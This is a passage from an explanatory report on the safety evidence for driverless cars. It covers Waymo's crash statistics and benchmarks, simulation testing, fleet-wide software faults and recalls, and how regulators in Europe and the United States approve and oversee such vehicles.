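After a death, the fleet has to drive further, because a record with one death is weaker evidence of a low rate than an equally long record with none. Kalra and Paddock give a formula for this case too, which produces these distances:

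| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence of matching human drivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Measuring a death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. A fleet about as safe as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to estimate its death rate to within 20%, and it would kill about 96 people in that distance. By a similar calculation, a fleet that was 10% safer than human drivers would need about 22 billion miles to show that it was safer at all, even if its deaths came at exactly the expected rate. No regulator could wait that long before deciding whether to allow such a car on the road.

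Injuries are much more common than deaths. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet that injured nobody could pass the same test in about 4 million miles. Most of the useful road evidence so far is therefore about injuries.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle. About a third were in Phoenix, and the rest in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

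Waymo gives the difference as 55 crashes and the exact reduction as 94.82%, which is enough to recover the approximate counts:

human benchmark = 55 ÷ 0.9482 ≈ 58 crashes

Waymo = 58 − 55 = 3 crashes

The rates for each city point to the same total, with one crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere. The same method works for less serious crashes:

| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
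|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three crashes is a small number, and chance could easily have made it one or six. If we allow for that and treat the benchmark as exact, the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between about 85% and 99%, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

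The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with a benchmark of 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a benchmark of 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a car has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind.

### Deaths

At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, average human driving would have killed about three people over Waymo's distance:

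expected deaths = 1.09 × 2.713 ≈ 3.0

Chen and colleagues put the American rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 3.0 to 3.8 deaths.

Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, but they are not blamed in the known accounts. On 19 January 2025 a Tesla going about 95 miles an hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light. One person died, and police arrested the Tesla's driver, according to Humanoid Liability, a site that tracks such incidents. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. On 7 August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

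Reyes Law, a Texas law firm, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026 and considers their causes unproven. Before the Dallas crash, the firm had found no public report of a death that a Waymo was determined to have caused.

The national death rate is a poor comparison for these crashes because it includes freeways and country roads. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide figures for a closer comparison in *Rise of the machines*. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In the cities where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

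If the law firm's count is complete, at most two of Waymo's fatal crashes fall within that distance, because the Dallas crash came later. A fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes would have two or fewer over that distance about 6% of the time. The result is encouraging but falls just short of the usual 95% standard. The comparison is also rough, because Waymo's cars may do more of their driving on slow streets than people do, and fewer crashes there are fatal.

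Kalra and Paddock's calculation counts every death regardless of fault, so the San Francisco death alone raises the distance Waymo needs to drive from 275 million to 435 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to assess deaths separately, and includes them in its figure for serious injuries. It also cites its simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation of known crashes cannot include new kinds of crash that the software itself might cause.

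### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's percentages depend as much on the benchmark as on its own crashes. The company builds the benchmark from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too little for a comparison. The results therefore can't be used to settle the dispute over whether its cars should be allowed on California's freeways.

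Waymo then adjusts for where in each county its cars drive. If its cars drive a tenth of their miles in one district, that district's human crash rate counts for a tenth of the benchmark. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be too low for one city or too high for the other. Waymo cannot make the same adjustment for time of day because the estimates of human mileage are yearly averages, although crash rates are higher late at night.

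Human drivers fail to report many crashes, while federal rules require Waymo to report even minor ones. Police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, according to an official American estimate, so Waymo raises the human benchmark for these crashes by dividing it by 0.68. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious-injury crashes or crashes that deploy airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

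A crash rate can nearly double depending on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's record counts crashed vehicles, because it covers only the fleet's own cars and miles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million. Comparing Waymo's cars with the first number would make them look almost twice as dangerous as they should. Chen and colleagues' human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles also counts crashes, so it shouldn't be compared with Waymo's rate.

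Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data also leave out vehicles that made no contact. This makes the comparison fair, but it means a fleet could make the traffic around it more dangerous without this appearing in its own figures. For example, if a driverless car brakes for no reason and the two cars behind it collide while avoiding it, Waymo does not count that crash.

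### Checking the record in other ways

Waymo's method has been peer reviewed in a study covering fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% below the human benchmark, with an uncertainty range of 87% to 99%. Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than that of human drivers in any of the 11 crash types studied, but some types had so few crashes that the analysis could have missed a moderate increase.

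Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting. The reinsurer Swiss Re led a study with Waymo that counted claims by other people over 25.3 million miles. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, reports nine property damage claims and two injury claims, 88% and 92% below the human rates. Those percentages imply that human drivers would have produced about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance.

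Claims are also a better measure of responsibility than crash counts, since a driver who runs into a stopped Waymo would not normally have a claim against the company. The study also compared Waymo with recent car models, to test whether it had fewer claims only because its vehicles were newer. Waymo's claims were still 86% and 90% lower. But there were only two injury claims, and Waymo took part in this study too.

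Teoh and colleagues worked independently of Waymo, except that they had to use its mileage figures. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked of each whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. This reduced Waymo's driverless record to 64 crashes in about 50 million miles:

Waymo = 64 ÷ 50 million ≈ 1.28 per million miles

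human drivers = 900,509 ÷ 222 billion ≈ 4.06 per million miles

Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. The researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report is subjective, but at least two of the three had to agree on each case or discuss it until they did. The study is still a preprint.

The results varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though this figure is based on two crashes.

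San Francisco matters because it supplies more than half of the serious crashes in Waymo's own benchmark. Waymo reports that its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues' figures for injury crashes alone imply a reduction of about 76%, so part of the gap arises because their overall result also counts crashes that only damaged property. Most of the rest probably comes from the difference in human benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues used the rate for the whole urban area around the city, which is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo used a rate of 6.71, which gives more weight to the city's busiest districts and adds unreported crashes.

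Waymo's cars drove mostly where its customers were, so a benchmark that includes quiet suburbs probably understates how often human drivers would crash on the same streets. But Waymo's adjustment for this amplifies any error in the local crash and mileage data. Its cars come out safer than human drivers in San Francisco with or without the adjustment, but exactly how much safer is uncertain.

### Objections to the comparison

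Waymo or its partners produced most of the favourable studies, and the company chooses which outcomes to display. Waymo responds that its crash reports are public, that anyone can download the data behind its percentages, and that journals have reviewed its methods. Teoh and colleagues provide a better answer, because they work outside the company and reached a similar conclusion using a different method. However, nobody outside Waymo has measured its mileage, and an error in that figure would affect every study.

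A more basic objection is that the average driver is a lower standard than the careful and competent driver in British law. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States and distraction in 10%. Waymo replies that it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how far they travel. In simulations, however, it compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard.

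The size of the reduction partly answers this objection. Waymo's true number of serious crashes could plausibly be as high as nine, so its advantage over careful drivers would be in doubt only if they had about 85% fewer serious crashes than average drivers. That might be hard to achieve, because other people crash into careful drivers too. A low crash rate still does not show that a car takes particular precautions, such as slowing down for an ice-cream van.

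Robotaxis also travel without passengers. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Having nobody in the car to be hurt lowers the injury figures even if the driving is no safer. Waymo points out that its reduction in airbag deployments, which do not depend on who is in the car, is just as large as its reduction in injuries.

Cheap robotaxis might lead to more driving, but Waymo argues that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel its safety benefit. It is more useful to ask how much human driving its cars replace. If they cause 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, 100 Waymo miles cause as many injury crashes as 18 human-driven miles, so the total rises only if those 100 miles replace fewer than 18 miles of human driving. That is unlikely for passengers who would otherwise have driven or taken a taxi, but quite possible for those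 who would have taken the bus.

### Other companies' fleets

None of this evidence applies to other companies' cars. American operators have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that this makes it impossible to know how often other companies' vehicles crash. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report involving Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023. That record could be excellent or terrible, depending on whether Cruise's cars had driven 40 million miles or 4 million.

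*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that all American operators together had driven about 300 million miles by the end of 2025, including about 170 million by Waymo. The estimate is rough because it averages two figures for Waymo's share, 49% of miles in an industry total and 68% of federal crash reports. Using crash reports to estimate miles assumes that all companies crash at the same rate, which is what researchers want to test. Outside the United States, Apollo Go has a distance figure, 390 million kilometres, but it is not evidence of safety without a comparable count of crashes.

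Researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes different fleets have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) does this with federal reports from every American operator, using a language model to sort the crash descriptions into standard types. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes were also much less common. In serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were in front about eight times as often as they were behind, while human drivers were in each position equally often.

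That comparison cannot show how safe a fleet is. If a company's cars had ten times as many crashes of every type, the mixture of types would be the same. Most of the driverless crashes also involved Waymo cars. When Jang left Waymo out, the rear-end result looked similar, but so few crashes remained that driverless cars might have been the rear car anywhere from never to almost half as often as they were the front car.

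Jang also measured the effect of empty cars. About 28% of serious crashes involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. Among driverless cars carrying passengers, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap, although cars with passengers may also drive on different roads and at different times.

### New software and new cities

Each software update changes how an autonomous car drives, so a crash record from before the update may not describe the car after it. Kalra and Paddock's calculation doesn't account for this, because it assumes a constant death rate. Jang's study of insurance pricing treats each software release as a new risk, because an insurer cannot assume it will behave like the last one. For example, a version trained mainly in Phoenix might do worse on San Francisco's more crowded streets.

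In the first half of 2026 Waymo's fleet drove roughly 16 million miles a month. At that pace, a software version would need about 17 months to reach 275 million miles, so no version would come close if the company released a new one every month. A disastrous release would soon become obvious, because a fleet that drove like average humans would have about three serious crashes a month. But a release that doubled Waymo's own rate of serious crashes would cause only about one extra crash every six months, and by then the company would have replaced the software several times.

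Waymo therefore combines the miles driven by all its versions, and points out that most of those miles are recent. It decides whether a new version is ready through separate tests and a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. The long record provides some evidence about this process. Waymo's injury crash rate was 80% below the human benchmark after 7.1 million miles and 82% below it after 271.3 million, despite years of changes. This makes it less likely that Waymo's success came from one lucky version, but it doesn't guarantee that the next version will be as safe.

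The same problem arises when a fleet moves to a new city. In his insurance study, Jang estimated how much weight an insurer should give each city's own Waymo record rather than the pattern across all the cities. Even in four cities where Waymo already operated, the weight on the local record ranged from 12% to 46%. An insurer has no local record for a city where Waymo has never driven.

### Making rare events common

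Because a new version cannot drive hundreds of millions of miles before its release, developers test it in simulation. Simulating ordinary traffic would waste most of the computing time, because almost nothing dangerous happens in it. Accelerated testing makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects the results for the increase.

Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 is dangerous in real traffic. A simulator makes one in ten dangerous, which is 1,000 times as many, so each resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash. If the car crashes 20 times in 1,000 simulated cut-ins, its estimated rate in real traffic is:

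crash rate = 20 × (1 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 2 in 100,000 cut-ins

Without acceleration, the simulator would need about a million cut-ins to produce the same 20 crashes. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, apply it to whole journeys. At each moment, their simulator multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make by the chance that it would cause a crash, then adds up the results for each vehicle. It makes the vehicle with the highest total more likely to make a dangerous move, while all the others drive normally. Because the simulator records how much it has changed the odds, it can calculate what the crash rate would have been in normal traffic.

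The correction works only if the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. If no simulated driver ever reverses down a slip road, making dangerous events more frequent will not show how the car responds to a driver who does. Liu and colleagues compared their simulated human drivers with crash data from Michigan and found 2.93 crashes per million miles in the simulation, against 3.00 in reality. They had adjusted how often the simulated drivers made mistakes to match real crash statistics, so the close agreement is weaker evidence of realism than it appears.

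The researchers combine this test with one more like a driving examination. The car faces a set of common situations, each in many versions, most of them difficult. For cut-ins, the researchers graded difficulty by how hard the car would have to brake, using 11,701 real cut-ins as a guide. They ran each version three times, and the car failed a situation if it collided even once.

In October 2026 Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, published the results for Autoware, the open-source driving system that Ishii also studied. In simulation it passed 6 of 14 situations. These are some of them:

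| Situation | Versions tested | Share ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Person crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Car turns left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Car turns right | 37 | 32.4% | Fail |
| Oncoming car strays into the lane | 51 | 71.2% | Fail |
| Person crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% | Fail |

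The last row describes the kind of situation in which Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Autoware was also overcautious in several situations that it passed. It overreacted to about four in five cut-ins, which could cause the driver behind to hit it.

In the simulated journeys, Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports that the simulation took about 3,500 journeys and 936 hours on several powerful computers. The car also stopped unexpectedly at certain simulated roundabouts, a fault nobody had been looking for. Autoware's developers fixed it after the researchers told them.

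Liu and colleagues then took two real cars to a test track. A Tesla Model 3 running a 2024 version of Full Self-Driving passed both tests, one with another vehicle and one with a vulnerable road user. A Lincoln running Autoware did too little to avoid danger. They ran these trials to show that the method works outside a simulator, and two situations are far too few to judge the Tesla.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results for Autoware cannot be applied to commercial robotaxis. The results also do not show how well the method would measure the crash rate of a much safer car. Autoware crashed once every 330 miles, so even an ordinary simulation would soon have revealed that it was dangerous. It is harder to distinguish a car that crashes once in 300,000 miles from one that crashes once in 600,000, because small errors in the simulated traffic could affect the measured crash rates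 more than the difference between the cars does.

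## How one fault spreads through a fleet

A fleet's crash rate doesn't show whether the crashes share a cause. Suppose 20,000 cars drive past 1,000 roadworks, 20 cars at each. If people are driving and one in 1,000 misreads the cones, about 20 cars enter a closed lane, most likely at 20 different sites. If the cars all run the same software and it misreads the cones at just one site, 20 cars also enter a closed lane, but all at that site. The error rate is the same, but in the second case one road crew faces all 20 cars.

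The second case is a common-cause failure. Human errors aren't fully independent either, because fog or a badly placed sign can mislead many drivers at once. But drivers differ in eyesight, experience and caution, so a bad sign rarely misleads all of them.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers introduced the beta-factor model in the 1970s because their calculations made backups look too good. The model divides a unit's failures into those that affect it alone and those that strike all the units together. The share that strikes all of them is β:

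shared failures = β × all failures

separate failures = (1 − β) × all failures

The brake valve in the earlier example has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. The table shows the chance that every valve fails in the same hour, first if failures are independent and then if 5% of them are shared.

| Valves | Independent failures | β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
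| 2 | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 trillion | About 1 in 200,000 |

Even with a small β, the second valve helps far less than in the simple calculation, and the third hardly helps. For a programming error, β is close to 100% if the backup computer runs the same code on the same data.

The model fits a fleet less well because it assumes that a shared cause makes every unit fail. Cars with the same flaw fail only when they meet its trigger. For example, a rare arrangement of cones affects only the few cars that pass it, while a citywide power cut affects nearly every car at once.

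Consider a flaw that shows itself once in 100,000 miles, in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, which is close to Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026:

failures per week = 4,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 40

A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet the same situation about once in eight years. Human drivers who together covered 4 million miles a week would also meet it 40 times a week. The software misjudges it every time, which results in 40 failures a week, but if only one in 50 of the human drivers misjudged it, they would average less than one.

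### Waymo and the closed lanes

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned freeway work zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and the next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again. Waymo gave this account in its recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

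Waymo found two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a work zone. It also sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards and too little to staying out of the closed lane. The second cause is the kind of ranking mistake that a rulebook (a ranked list of driving rules) is meant to expose before a car is on the road.

Waymo decided on 8 June to recall all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. In a recall, the manufacturer reports a safety defect and corrects it. Waymo owned the cars and corrected this defect by sending them new software, so nobody had to take them to a garage. The update made the cars better at recognizing work zones, ranked these zones higher among freeway hazards, and made a car slow down if it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a work zone. It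 began installing the update on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June.

About three months later the entries began again. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a later recall filing that describes at least eight entries between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo released an update to keep its cars away from closed lanes, but within days three more cars drove into coned-off lanes.

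| Date in 2026 | Cars that entered closed lanes |
|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 |
| 19 April | 5 |
| 18 May | 7 |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 |
| 9 November | 3 |

The last date comes from Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles gives 5 November as the date of the three-car entry on Highway 101 that it cited against the company. There may have been two such entries, or one of the dates may be wrong.

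On 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, which it announced on 17 November. It said the Highway 101 entry had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", as quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). It also cited the Waymo that had tried to pass police cars as they slowed traffic on Interstate 280. The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

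Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Rivers reports that each appears to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, one early press report gave 3,871, but that is the number in the June recall. The first November recall concerns closed freeway lanes. At the end of the month Waymo still had no permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways.

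The other recall concerns people who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. If the car moved off because it could no longer see the officer, it made a mistake like that of Uber's test car in Tempe, which discarded its earlier observations of Elaine Herzberg. Waymo finished updating its cars for this fault on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

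None of the entries into closed lanes reported in November caused a collision or an injury, so they would not appear in a table of crashes. Their number also doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are worse than people at avoiding closed lanes, since human drivers enter work zones too. The repetition is more worrying than the total, because either the June update did not remove the original causes or the cars had another fault that produced the same behaviour. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, but the November recall also includes the sixth, so the newer design did not prevent the problem.

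### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on too early. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

A long-standing feature kept the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. Neither the feature nor the new prediction method was obviously dangerous alone, since the feature had not caused this behaviour before and a change to prediction might not seem to need testing with school buses.

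The first known case was on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions linked to the fault.

In a letter described by The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passings that school year. Five happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. In one of the 19 cases, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The NTSB, the transport accident investigator, is examining further cases in Austin, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after the update.

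On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the update had been adequate. The review covers 2,895 cars, and the agency said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This doesn't prove that the update failed, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. The first known case came only eight weeks before the update was finished, while the review opened almost a year afterwards. A fault that had become much rarer could still produce most of its incidents in the longer period. Waymo says its cars have had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Still, the January cases show that the cars went on passing buses after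 the update, whether from the same cause or another one.

### Stalls and the queue for help

Cars with the same software can also stop at the same time. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped while they waited for help from remote staff. The queue for that help can build up quickly.

A fleet of 1,000 cars might have 40 remote assistants who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 80 a minute. If each car asks for help once every two hours on a normal day, the assistants receive about eight requests a minute, roughly a tenth of what they can handle.

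Now the power fails, and each car reaches a dark junction after every six minutes of driving and asks for help there. If nobody had to wait, the cars would make about 154 requests a minute. The assistants cannot keep up, so a queue forms. It stops growing only when so many cars are waiting that the rest send just 80 requests a minute:

time between one car's requests = 1,000 cars ÷ 80 per minute = 12.5 minutes

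waiting time = 12.5 − 6 minutes driving − 0.5 minutes being helped = 6 minutes

cars stopped at any moment = 80 × 6.5 = 520

More than half the fleet is now stopped at junctions, although every car is following its instructions and no assistant is slow. The company could avoid the queue by having about 77 assistants on duty instead of 40, but most of them would be idle on ordinary days. Or it could change the software so that cars asked for help at only one dark junction in three. They would then make about 54 requests a minute, which 40 assistants could answer. But the cars would have to decide for themselves at the other dark junctions, so their decisions would need to be more reliable.

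Extra assistants cannot help if the cars cannot reach them. A power cut can disable mobile-phone masts as well as traffic lights, and a company's servers can fail. Each car therefore needs a safe plan for a lost connection, such as crossing junctions carefully by the ordinary rules or parking where it blocks nobody. 520 waiting cars would do much less harm at the kerb than in the middle of junctions.

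### Sending a fix to every car

A shared fault can also have a shared fix. In an ordinary recall, many owners never bring their cars in, but Waymo owns its cars and could update all of them in about two weeks. Finding and preparing the fix took longer:

| | School buses, 2025 | Work zones, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First event in the recall filing | 22 September | 11 April |
| First cars updated | 5 November | 16 June |
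| Last cars updated | 17 November | 29 June |
| Days from first event to first update | 44 | 66 |
| Days to update the fleet | 12 | 13 |

Faster installation would have made little difference to either total. A company saves more time by noticing sooner that scattered incidents share a cause, which is difficult when the incidents harm nobody and look like ordinary bad driving.

A fast update can also spread a new fault to every car, so companies often release software in stages. The table shows the release of an update with the flaw from the earlier example, which appears once in 100,000 miles.

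| Week | Share of fleet updated | Miles driven with the update | Expected failures | Chance that at least one has occurred so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40,000 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 2 | 10% | 400,000 | 4 | 99% |
| 3 | 100% | 4 million | 40 | Nearly 100% |

If the company recognises the flaw by the end of the second week and stops the rollout, it has about four failures instead of 44. But the first stage will probably miss the flaw, and a smaller fleet would need longer at every stage. The early cars must also drive in the right places and at the right times, since cars testing an update in July, for example, would meet few school buses.

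When an update corrects a known danger, releasing it in stages leaves the old fault in the cars still waiting for it. The last of Waymo's 12 school-bus citations was on 14 November, before the update had reached every car. During a staged release, the fleet also runs two versions at once, and cars running different versions have to be safe around each other. Going back to the old version can also be unsafe, as Knight Capital discovered when it removed the new code from its seven working servers.

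Before any release, engineers run regression tests, which repeat old tests to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. The August 2025 release shows why they should repeat every test, not only those that seem related to the change. After an incident, the company can add a simulation of it to the tests. It should also vary the details, for example by moving the cones or hiding the officer for two seconds instead of one. Otherwise, the software may pass by handling only one exact scene.

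A company can sometimes keep its cars away from a danger before its engineers understand the fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect reported by Waymo, whose cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. As a stopgap, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and changed the cars' maps, and NHTSA recorded that all the affected cars had these changes by 20 April 2026. Such limits can also move the risk elsewhere, since a car barred from the freeway makes the same trip on streets with pedestrians and junctions.

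A company or a regulator can also ground the whole fleet. Aviation authorities did this to the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes within five months killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused the same flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down. Unlike grounded airliners, thousands of cars stopped where they were would cause the kind of blockage described above. Unless the danger is immediate, a grounding order for cars should let them finish their trips and drive to a depot.

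### What to require of a fleet

Most of the requirements in earlier sections apply to one car at a time. A fleet could almost always meet them and still send seven cars into the same work zone. The examples below use invented numbers to show what a fleet-level requirement might add.

| Subject | Requirement for one car | Additional requirement for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Closed lanes | Do not enter | After two entries with the same apparent cause, keep all cars away from similar closures until engineers have found it |
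| Dark traffic lights | Cross as at a four-way stop | Never have more than ten cars stopped for over two minutes in one district |
| Remote help | Ask when unsure | Answer 95% of requests within 30 seconds, even in a citywide power cut |
| Lost connection | Reach a safe place to stop | Show that all the cars in a district can do so at once without blocking emergency routes |
| New software | Pass the tests | Release it in stages, with a safe way to stop or reverse the release |

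Limits on repeated and simultaneous failures are easier to defend than a limit on the total number of failures a fleet may have in a week, which would be unfair to large fleets. Ten companies with 400 cars each could do as much harm as one company with 4,000 and never reach the weekly limit, and a big fleet of safe cars may prevent more crashes than a small one. The operator of a large fleet has less excuse for repeated failures, because its cars encounter a flaw sooner than a small fleet's would. Simultaneous failures can do more harm than the same number spread over a year, because a city has a limited number of ambulances and police officers.

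The requirement should also specify what evidence would allow a restricted fleet to return. California wants Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond safely to work zones and emergency vehicles, but the published accounts of the order give no number. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times in the 37 days to 6 November. If the entries were independent and the cars drove as far on freeways as before, a fixed fleet would need about two weeks without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all:

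days needed = 3 ÷ (8 ÷ 37) ≈ 14

The 3 is the number of entries expected if nothing had changed, in which case the chance of seeing none is about 5%. To show that the rate had fallen by at least 90%, the fleet would need ten times as long, or about 20 weeks.

Both figures are probably too low, because the entries may not have been independent. If the eight entries came from only four closures that each misled two cars, the times would double. A test fleet that drove a tenth as far, with a trained specialist in each car, would need ten times as long. Waymo could test far more arrangements of cones on a closed track or in simulation, as long as it includes the ones its cars misread in April, May and the autumn.

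## Who checks the requirement, before and after cars are on the road

California could bar Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 because the company needed a state permit to run them. No federal official had approved the software before it went on the road. In most of Europe, an authority would have had to examine it first.

Europe uses type approval. Under the law of the European Union (2024), an authority "certifies that a type of vehicle, system, component or separate technical unit" meets the rules, and the approval covers every car of that type. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government acts later if it finds a defect.

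### One taxi under both systems

Suppose a driverless taxi with no steering wheel or pedals drives well but has a flaw nobody at the company has noticed. After a collision, it sometimes pulls over to clear the road without checking whether anyone is trapped underneath.

| Stage | Approval before sale (Europe) | Self-certification (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| How the company manages safety | The authority audits it | No federal audit |
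| The driving software | The authority examines the evidence and can demand more tests | No federal standard covers it |
| The missing steering wheel | Rules now allow for such designs | The company may need an exemption |
| Carrying passengers | National or local permission | State permission, which varies widely |
| After a crash | The company reports to the authority | The company reports to the federal regulator |
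| After a serious flaw appears | The authority can withdraw approval | The company recalls the taxis |

A European authority might catch the flaw before the taxi carries passengers, but only if somebody asks what the taxi does in the seconds after a crash. A test drive would not reveal it, because the taxi would not hit anyone. In the United States, no federal official has the job of asking, though a state official might. If nobody asks, the flaw could stay hidden until the taxi drags someone along the road.

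American law is stricter about the taxi's hardware than about its software. The company would not need an exemption to install the same flawed software in an ordinary car with a steering wheel.

### What the UN rules require

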